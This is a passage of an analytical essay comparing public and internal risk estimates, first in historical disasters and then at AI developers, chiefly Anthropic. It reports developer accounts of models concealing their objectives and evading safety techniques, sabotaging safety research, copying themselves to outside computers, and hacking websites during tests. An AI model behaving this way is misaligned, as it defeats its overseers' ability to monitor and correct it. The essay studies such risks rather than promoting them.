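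Atkins has suggested a safe harbor for a different purpose, under which companies would not be liable for failing to mention the effects of well-publicized events likely to affect most companies. They could then drop generic warnings and concentrate on their own risks. Atkins also suggested a shared list of common risks that companies could refer to. Some investors object. Hutchinson reports in *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* that the California pension fund CalPERS agrees that boilerplate doesn't serve investors but opposes replacing company-specific warnings with a shared list. Companies might keep their long lists anyway. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that most continued to publish extensive warnings after the SEC tried to shorten them in 2020.

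A safe harbor for candid risk estimates would need to protect sincere statements but not insincere ones. SB 53's good-faith exception partly does this, but only for claims brought under the law's own ban. A lawyer for someone injured in an accident could still use a developer's risk report to show that the developer foresaw the accident.

Under a 2005 US federal law, hospitals can report errors to registered safety organizations, and patients' lawyers generally can't use those reports in court. Patients can still sue over the injury, using medical records and other evidence. A similar law for AI would let developers record high estimates of risk without creating evidence against themselves.

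The main objection is that an internal estimate may be the best proof that a company knew of a danger and ignored it. An injured person who can't use the estimate may lose a case they deserved to win, and the company has less reason to act on what it knows. The hospital law also keeps the protected reports confidential, so copying it would probably make internal estimates franker without making them public. For developers to publish those estimates, the protection would have to continue after publication, and courts would still need a way to check that the company believed the number it published. Even with protection from civil suits, fear of prosecution could discourage honesty. Italian scientists, for example, stood trial over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

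## Evidence from internal documents

Internal papers can show a gap more directly than forecast records or interest rates, because someone wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. Papers from a space agency, a power company, an aviation regulator and an oil company have all seemed to show that the organization knew a risk was worse than it said publicly. Whether they actually show this depends on who held the internal figure and what it measured.

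### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 per flight.

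The engineers didn't all agree with each other, though. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure due to the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

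Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to NASA's managers than to NASA's engineers.

The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 looks more like a target than the result of a calculation, because they used it for both the engines and the whole shuttle. NASA's Harry Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that an internal safety analysis gave the same figure for a failure of the solid rocket boosters, the part that destroyed Challenger. A shuttle needs both its engines and its boosters to work, so the total risk should be higher than the risk from either one.

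There is also some evidence of deliberate understatement. NASA needed a risk analysis because it planned to launch a probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that boosters like the shuttle's had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA chose to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers complained that the analysts had disregarded their own data and set the risk "apparently per sponsor direction". NASA officials replied that the data came from unmanned rockets and that the shuttle, which carried people, was built to a higher standard. They may have believed this, but they had little evidence for it.

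The engineers' views became known because Feynman (1987) asked three engineers at Marshall and their manager to each write down the chance that the engines would fail on a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that nobody could quantify the risk, then said under questioning that he was 100% confident, "minus epsilon", and finally that epsilon was 1 in 100,000. Asking for written answers is a good way to find out what people think before they hear one another. But the manager was talking to a presidential commissioner, so his answer may not have been his private judgement.

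Feynman suggested in the appendix that managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or sincerely believed what they said because they hardly talked to their engineers. He later combined these explanations, proposing that senior managers knew they had oversold the shuttle to Congress but preferred not to hear about its problems, because ignorance let them be more "honest" when they asked for money. He admitted that many people had told him this was wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones summarizes, concluded instead that the managers were sincere, and blamed the accident on mistakes rather than misconduct. If Vaughan is right, the gap was between a number the leadership believed and what the engineers thought, but if Feynman is right, the leaders knew they had exaggerated and may not have believed the number either.

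NASA later adopted the kind of risk analysis it had avoided, and the results show that the engineers had been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to re-estimate the risk of the early flights. It put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). A newspaper report quoted on the space-history site collectSPACE gives 1 in 10 for the 16 flights up to and including Challenger. If the 1 in 10 figure is right, the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of 10 and the managers' by a factor of 10,000.

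The retrospective figure may be a little high, since if the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had only about an 8% chance of completing the 24 safe flights before Challenger. But the engineers clearly didn't know the true number. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that even a detailed analysis just before the accident would have produced an estimate about five times too low, because nobody yet appreciated the dangers that destroyed Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

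### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) officially expected its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to face tsunamis of no more than about 6 meters. In 2008, TEPCO's own staff calculated that one could reach 15.7 meters. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached about 15 meters and flooded the plant, whose reactors then melted down.

These heights rest on different assumptions, so the large difference between them may not reflect a gap between what TEPCO published and what its executives believed. In 2002 a government panel concluded that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. TEPCO's staff calculated what such an earthquake would do to the plant, but the official figure did not include it. An executive could therefore accept the calculation and still think the earthquake too unlikely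 to plan for. To establish a gap, we would need separate evidence of how likely the executives thought the earthquake was.

The staff took the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, who asked a civil engineering society to study the method before TEPCO built any defenses. He may have honestly doubted the method, or he may have wanted to postpone an expensive decision. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator four days before the disaster, and the public learned of it that August. The company at first described it as a trial calculation without a firm basis. In 2012, however, TEPCO acknowledged having worried that adding protection against severe accidents would alarm local residents and encourage opponents of nuclear power.

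Japanese courts have disagreed about how much weight to give the calculation. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state wasn't liable for the accident, but called the calculation reasonable, according to the industry body JAIF. A month later, in a suit brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as probably the largest award in Japanese history.

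On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, ending the only criminal trial over the accident (AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised*, 2025). The court held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to Newsday. That June, the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award on similar grounds (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). These rulings concern what the executives had a legal duty to foresee, so they don't settle what Muto privately thought in 2008.

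### The 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the 737 MAX keep flying. It ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover from such a dive, but its directive didn't mention MCAS. In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told two congressional leaders in a briefing that the crash was a "one-off".

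By then the FAA had a much more alarming forecast. On 3 December 2018, its staff estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The forecast assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* calls the second assumption far too generous. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

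In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the death toll from MAX crashes to 346, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. The public learned of the forecast only when the committee released it at a hearing that December. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) reported that the forecast implied a substantially greater risk than either the FAA or Boeing had indicated publicly.

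The FAA told FlightGlobal that such analyses are one of several tools it regularly uses. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, who took over after the crashes, said the purpose of this one was to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix the software. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that the FAA's review board had considered the instructions to pilots sufficient until the fix was ready.

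This defense has some force, because the forecast of 15 crashes was for a fleet flying without an MCAS fix, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. By a rough calculation, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years would be about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. With about 400 aircraft in service for eight months, the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 3%. An official who believed the forecast could therefore call the first crash a "one-off" and correctly infer from it that a second crash before the fix was unlikely.

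But a 3% chance of a fatal airliner crash from a single known fault is very high, and "one-off" doesn't convey that. *American Machinist*'s "US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification" reports that the risk the FAA calculated exceeded its own guideline. The FAA's public wording was therefore at least badly incomplete.

It is less clear whether Bahrami's reassurance was insincere. He told the House Transportation Committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the forecast. The FAA's staff had presented it to a review board in Seattle, and the agency refused to tell the committee who else had known about it. If the forecast never reached Bahrami, the FAA failed to pass on a warning, which is serious but different from hiding one.

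### ExxonMobil

For years ExxonMobil publicly emphasized doubts about climate science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as speculation or the output of unproven models. The company's own scientists had been making or compiling such projections since the late 1970s.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared every available warming projection that ExxonMobil's scientists documented between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists.

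Some managers had seen this work. In 1982 the company's environmental affairs staff circulated a long briefing on the greenhouse effect widely among managers and told them not to distribute it outside the company. Journalists revealed many of the papers in 2015, using archives and interviews with former employees.

ExxonMobil says that people who claim "Exxon knew" have mistaken an open scientific debate inside the company for an attempt to deceive the public. It also points out that its scientists published much of their research in journals. That is a fair reply to the charge that the company kept the science secret, but not to the charge that its executives misrepresented the science.

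The accuracy of the projections is weaker evidence of a gap than it may seem, because Raymond could have honestly distrusted forecasts that later came true. The 1982 briefing also came 17 years before his speech. But the evidence for warming grew much stronger over those years, so it would be strange if honest opinion at the company had moved towards doubt. The papers make a gap likely, though they can't show what any one executive thought.

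In 2019, a New York court ruled on the state attorney general's claim that ExxonMobil had told investors it planned for one future cost of carbon emissions while using a lower one internally. The published figure rose to as much as $80 a ton by 2040, and some internal figures were about half that. The judge found that the company used the published figure to forecast energy demand and the internal figures to budget for particular projects, and that the state had not proved that anyone was misled. He added that his ruling did not absolve the company of responsibility for climate change.

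### L'Aquila

By early 2009, months of small tremors had frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 31 March, the national civil protection agency brought a group of experts there to assess the danger. In a television interview recorded before they met, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

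Police were tapping the phone of the agency's head, Guido Bertolaso, in an unrelated corruption investigation. The day before the meeting, Bertolaso told a regional official by phone that the meeting would be a media operation. He said the experts would come to reassure people because a local technician's earthquake predictions were causing alarm. The press published the call in 2012.

The call shows that Bertolaso had settled on the message before the experts discussed the evidence, but not that he thought a large earthquake was likely. In the same call he said that a hundred small tremors were better than silence because they released energy. This is poor seismology, but he apparently believed it. The experts' view was more cautious than the message. According to the minutes, one of them said that a major earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

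In 2012 a court convicted six experts and De Bernardinis, the official who had spoken on television, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the experts but kept De Bernardinis's conviction and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

### Memos that nobody reads

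Almost all these documents became public because of a disaster, a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, which makes internal warnings look more accurate than they are. Suppose engineers at 1,000 plants each write a memo putting the annual risk of a disaster at 10%, when the true risk is 1%. After a year, about ten plants have had disasters. Investigators find those plants' memos, and the warnings look accurate. Nobody reads the other 990 memos, which would show that the engineers had overstated the risk tenfold.

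NASA's Apollo program produced a warning that no disaster vindicated. A risk analysis put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", according to Jones. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon without losing anyone in space. If a crew had died in space, the analysis would probably be as famous as the engineers' estimates for the shuttle, and people would cite it as proof that NASA knew the risk.

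The Apollo estimate may have been right when NASA's analysts made it, since Jones credits the program's success partly to its engineers' alarm about the danger. NASA kept the frightening number from the public because of how people might react. The case shows that an organization can conceal an internal estimate that turns out to be much too high.

The 737 MAX forecast has the same problem. The FAA makes such forecasts regularly, so a fair test would include forecasts for aircraft that kept flying safely. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes partly avoided this problem by testing every ExxonMobil projection they could find instead of picking the most alarming, although they could test only projections that had survived and become public.

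Hindsight also affects which dissenters people remember. Before Challenger, an outsider could have found an expert to support almost any figure between 1 in 35 and 1 in 100,000. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 became famous because a shuttle was lost. Some of those engineers had worried about the wrong fault. Feynman learned that the people who worked on the main engines were sure, when they saw the explosion, that the engines had caused it.

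Even a representative set of documents may not reveal what the decision makers thought. HSToday reports that after the MAX crashes, the Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes key safety decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet. If an organization doesn't record its reasons, its files can show that an estimate existed without showing whether anyone in charge read it, believed it or had a good reason to reject it. A single memo is usually evidence only of what some of the staff thought, which is just one of the things an organization's "belief" can mean.

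### The Ford Pinto memo

People can also misread a genuine document. The Ford Pinto was a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones publicized a Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved. By the memo's estimate, a safer fuel system would cost $11 per vehicle on 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, along with 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, a total benefit of $49.5 million. Many people concluded that Ford had decided it was cheaper to pay the victims of Pinto fires than to fix the car.

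The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the popular account of Ford's Pinto memo was wrong in almost every detail. The memo covered cars and light trucks across the whole American industry, not the Pinto specifically. It was about fires after rollovers, while the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. Its figure of $200,000 per death came from the federal safety regulator and represented the cost to society, not what Ford expected to pay in court. Ford prepared the memo for that regulator to argue against a proposed rule.

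Ford wrote the memo to influence a regulator and had a reason to make the rule look expensive, so the memo was closer to a published estimate than to a private judgement. It was also not specifically about the Pinto, so it should not be treated as a candid record of what Ford believed about that car.

Schwartz still found that the Pinto had a worse record in rear-end fires than comparable small cars, and he found other evidence that Ford had turned down inexpensive improvements to the car's fuel system. Unlike the memo, this evidence is specifically about the Pinto.

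## What AI developers say about risk to different audiences

People misread the Pinto memo because they mistook its subject and audience, and it is easy to misread AI developers' statements about risk in the same way. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published reports that rated the catastrophic risk from its models as "very low" or "low". The company also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and one of its senior researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. These statements are evidence of a gap only if they answer the same question, even though they sound contradictory.

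### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four catastrophic risks. One was misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend, for example by sabotaging safety research. Another was AI that automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or escapes human control. The other two were AI that helps people make known chemical and biological weapons and AI that helps them make novel ones. Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) lists the new ratings.

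| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

None of these ratings includes a probability, although Anthropic (2023), in its log of changes to its safety policy, says the reports "quantify risk". In February, the company said it was most concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. But it gave no baseline probability, so a 50% increase could be from 0.002% to 0.003% or from 20% to 30%.

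The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August edition, knows of no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". By August all four risks had the same label, so the labels no longer told readers which danger the company thought was greatest. The theory of interested senders predicts a few broad categories like these, but so does honest uncertainty about how to measure the risks. In a passage on automated research that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic admitted that its people "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A single number could have hidden that disagreement. (The February rating for automated research drew partly on a staff survey, and the outside evaluator METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report didn't adequately support it.)

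### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published rating of misalignment risk rose over ten months. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. In June, the summary of a document about Mythos 5 called the risk from that model "low", which Anthropic (2026) then corrected to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, Anthropic rated the risk as "low" for Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2.

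Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* and Benzinga. Mowshowitz reports that in one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Anthropic said that its existing arguments would likely still support a "very low" rating, but that it had chosen the more cautious one.

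Doubt about a safety argument is a legitimate reason to raise the risk rating, even if the argument stays the same. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. Someone who is 98% sure the argument is sound should put the risk at about 0.2%. Someone who is only 80% sure should put it at about 1.1%, more than five times higher.

It is harder to see how the arguments could still support "very low". The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic built the overall rating from three parts:

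| Source of misalignment risk | Anthropic's judgement before adding caution |
|---|---|
| Accidental misalignment, through eight pathways the company analyzed, such as a model copying itself to outside computers | Very low |
| Accidental misalignment, through any other pathway | Low |
| Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low |

The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, the total would be 2.1%. Mowshowitz makes the same objection about engineered misalignment, and is inclined to rate the overall risk "medium". Anthropic may have meant "very low" to describe only the eight pathways, or it may have used the labels loosely, but readers can't tell which without numbers.

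Anthropic also revised one of its past risk ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for eleven months. In August, the company raised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", though it said it had found no evidence of misuse. If the people who wrote the February rating didn't know the filters were off, they made an honest mistake, and the published rating matched what they believed. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of the reports, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming information when it didn't have to.

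### Lining up the questions

The ratings look very different from what the company and its staff have said elsewhere. On The Logan Bartlett Show in October 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports this range as the chance of AI destroying humanity, but Amodei included misuse and conflict between countries, and the catastrophe he described could leave many survivors.

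Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026, after a colleague resigned, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) also reports this estimate.

| Statement | Event | Models covered | Period | Conditions | Audience | Wording |
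|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February risk report | Catastrophe that a model's misaligned actions substantially enable | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Present models | Current safeguards | Public and regulators | "Very low but not negligible" |
| August risk report | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Position on 15 July 2026 | Current safeguards | Public and regulators | "Low" |
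| August risk report, on automated research | Very large harm from automated research | Future models | Not given | AI can do nearly everything humans do in research | Public and regulators | "At least plausible" |
| Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | Any AI | Not given | None | Podcast listeners | 10–25% |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI becomes able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Any AI | 6 to 12 months | None | Public | Could happen |
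| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Any AI | Within a decade | None | Public | Above 10% |
| Prospectus, October 2026 | Catastrophic or existential harm to humanity | Advanced AI from any developer | Not given | Greater risk with misuse, weaponization or high autonomy | Investors | Could happen |

The two estimates that differ most, "low" and "above 10%", mostly don't conflict. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the October 2025 report that called the risk "very low". When he gave his ten-year figure, he also judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), so he evidently expects the danger to come from later models.

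Both of Hubinger's judgements can be right. If the annual risk were 0.01% now and doubled every year, it would reach about 5% in the tenth year, and the chance of disaster over the decade would be about 10%. If the risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over the decade would mean about 1% a year, which few people would call very low when the outcome is human extinction. Anyone who accepts both judgements must therefore expect the risk to rise steeply.

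The number of developers covered only partly explains the contrast between Anthropic's rating and Hubinger's estimate. In February, Anthropic said its "very low but not negligible" misalignment rating would also hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Hubinger's estimate includes less careful developers, but the two assessments also cover different periods, which probably matters more.

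Amodei's warning about the internet is also consistent with the August report, since Anthropic rated only the models it had by 15 July and he was talking about the following year. The prospectus doesn't contradict the ratings either, because it describes existential harm only as a possibility.

Other differences are easy to miss because the same word can have different meanings. Under California's SB 53, an incident that kills 60 people can count as a catastrophe. In its February report, Anthropic used "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or global stability. The company could therefore rate catastrophic risk as very low while thinking a catastrophe in the legal sense was much more likely.

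### What the different questions don't explain

Some tension remains after these adjustments. In February Anthropic argued that its continued work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", partly because the work kept it in a position to do useful things. Many of those benefits lie in the future, while the risk ratings cover models that already exist. If Amodei is right about the odds of disaster, most of the danger also lies in the future, and a company that stays at the frontier may bring it closer. Anthropic discussed acceleration in a separate section, but a reader who looked only at the ratings would be weighing future benefits against the risks of current models. In August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic acknowledged that the balance could change as its models grew more capable.

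Numbers are also scarce where they would matter most. Amodei gave a range on a podcast and Hubinger gave a lower bound in a public reply to a colleague, but the risk reports rate risk only with labels. The prospectus warnings that Nolan quotes contain no probability either, and Nolan takes the 10 to 25% figure from Amodei's remarks, not the filing. This fits the prediction that legal liability pushes companies towards words instead of numbers, but it doesn't show that the company's leaders privately reject the labels.

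Anthropic has probably come closest to publishing Hubinger's view in the August report's passage on automated research. The company described a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and, within a year, makes progress equivalent to a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up. It called very large harm "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all research work. Someone who reads only the word "low" in the summary would have little idea that the report contains this passage.

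### Two readings of the prospectus

Reporters treated Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public, as unusually frank. In a September story, Reuters (2026) called the draft's warning of existential risk from AI "extraordinary" for a company that hoped to profit from the technology. When the filing became public on 26 October, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings.

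*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk disclosures fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. Mills counts 69,800 words in them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The next longest in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that is not generally thought to threaten human survival. Companies have strong legal reasons to list every hazard, so the length of these disclosures is poor evidence of candor.

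The more specific warnings are better evidence of what a company believes, because a company that only wanted legal protection could have written something much blander. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It said that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, because its models now do a growing share of that research. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

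In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the same document plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted credit for its mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. The filing also presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The August risk report described the same process as one of the main threats.

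These readings are compatible because reporters and Mowshowitz compared the filing with different things. Reporters compared it with filings from other companies selling shares, few of which mention the end of humanity. Mowshowitz compared it with how dangerous he thinks AI is. He thinks AI that builds AI will kill everyone by default, and someone with that view would find almost any prospectus too mild. Neither comparison shows what Anthropic's leaders privately believe.

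The best guide to what AI developers believe internally is what they and their staff have said in less formal settings, and Anthropic's prospectus looks mild by comparison. According to the website The State of AI, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In the prospectus, Anthropic said only that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", which could mean a few employees or all of them.

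But the informal statements aren't necessarily more honest than the formal ones. The State of AI notes that for years talk of existential risk did Anthropic little harm and helped set it apart from competitors. The founders' letter in the prospectus makes a similar pitch, describing the company as founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. A researcher replying to a colleague who has just quit is also addressing an audience. And lawyers shape the wording of any prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) anticipated this in September and tried to draft the extinction warning for them.

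### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has become less blunt about AI risk. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was founded that December, so Altman had no AI products to sell when he wrote it.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told an interviewer from StrictlyVC that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". That May he testified to the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. When another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence public statement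 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* said that people needed to solve AI's safety problems, but its tone was optimistic and it didn't mention extinction.

The change in Altman's statements once he had a company to protect may not mean that he hid his real view. "Greatest threat" is a ranking, and a 1% risk could still be the greatest. Several years of releasing models without a disaster might also have reassured him. The Senate exchange is stronger evidence that he held back, because it came only four months after "lights out" and two weeks before the extinction statement, so he probably hadn't changed his mind. But he may simply have followed the senator's lead.

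OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies models by whether they have "high" or "critical" capabilities to cause severe harm, not by how likely that harm is, so the ratings don't show how much risk OpenAI believes there is. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Capability and risk can differ widely. Anthropic's August report rated the risk "low", even though the company was treating its models as able to give significant help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons.

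### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's founders have been reluctant to commit to a number. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, *Q&A with Shane Legg on risks from AI*, Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. His estimate assumes AI reaches that level, so it isn't comparable with Hubinger's. Demis Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that any figure would imply too much precision, but that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used a very different tone with investors in its annual report for 2018, warning that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems that might damage its brands.

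Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) aims to prevent catastrophic misuse of the company's models in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons. These positions are compatible, because LeCun was dismissing the idea that AI would take over, while the framework is mainly about people who misuse it. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which is closer to the position LeCun rejected. This difference may simply reflect a disagreement between the two men.

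Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that there was perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of AI ending humanity. The numbers in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) concern test results, which can't be converted into a chance of catastrophe. For example, xAI aims for a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Mowshowitz recalls Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Musk's estimate is close to Amodei's, yet the risk factors took up 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, compared with 93 in Anthropic's.

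## What people inside AI companies say, and what company papers show

Comparing a developer's public statements with each other can't show what its staff think privately. Employees hear those private opinions directly, and since 2024 many have described them in public or to reporters. Most accuse their employers of taking too much risk, which is different from accusing them of publishing an estimate that nobody believes. Two people who both put the risk of disaster at 10% can still disagree about whether to keep building AI.

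### The 2024 departures and open letter

Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its "core priorities". He was describing a disagreement about what to do, not about the size of the risk.

In mid-2023, OpenAI promised Leike's team a fifth of its computing power. The team got around 1 or 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Lawfare concluded from the team's collapse that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. If so, Altman, who had signed a statement ranking AI with nuclear war, would have been overstating his private concern, whereas critics usually allege that companies understate theirs. The shortfall is weak evidence of this, because leaders who sincerely feared AI might still have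 used the chips to serve ChatGPT's customers.

On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for more freedom to speak. The Washington Times (2024) quotes them as saying that the companies had "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities, their safeguards and "the risk levels of different kinds of harm". The signatories accused the companies of withholding information, not of falsifying it, and a company that withholds its risk estimate has no published estimate that could differ from its internal one.

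The letter also warned of human extinction, but the signatories pointed out that the companies' leaders had already done so. The Washington Times couldn't reach OpenAI for comment, but noted that the company had promoted a hotline for anonymous reports. Such reports might alert managers to a hidden estimate, but they wouldn't make it public.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful.

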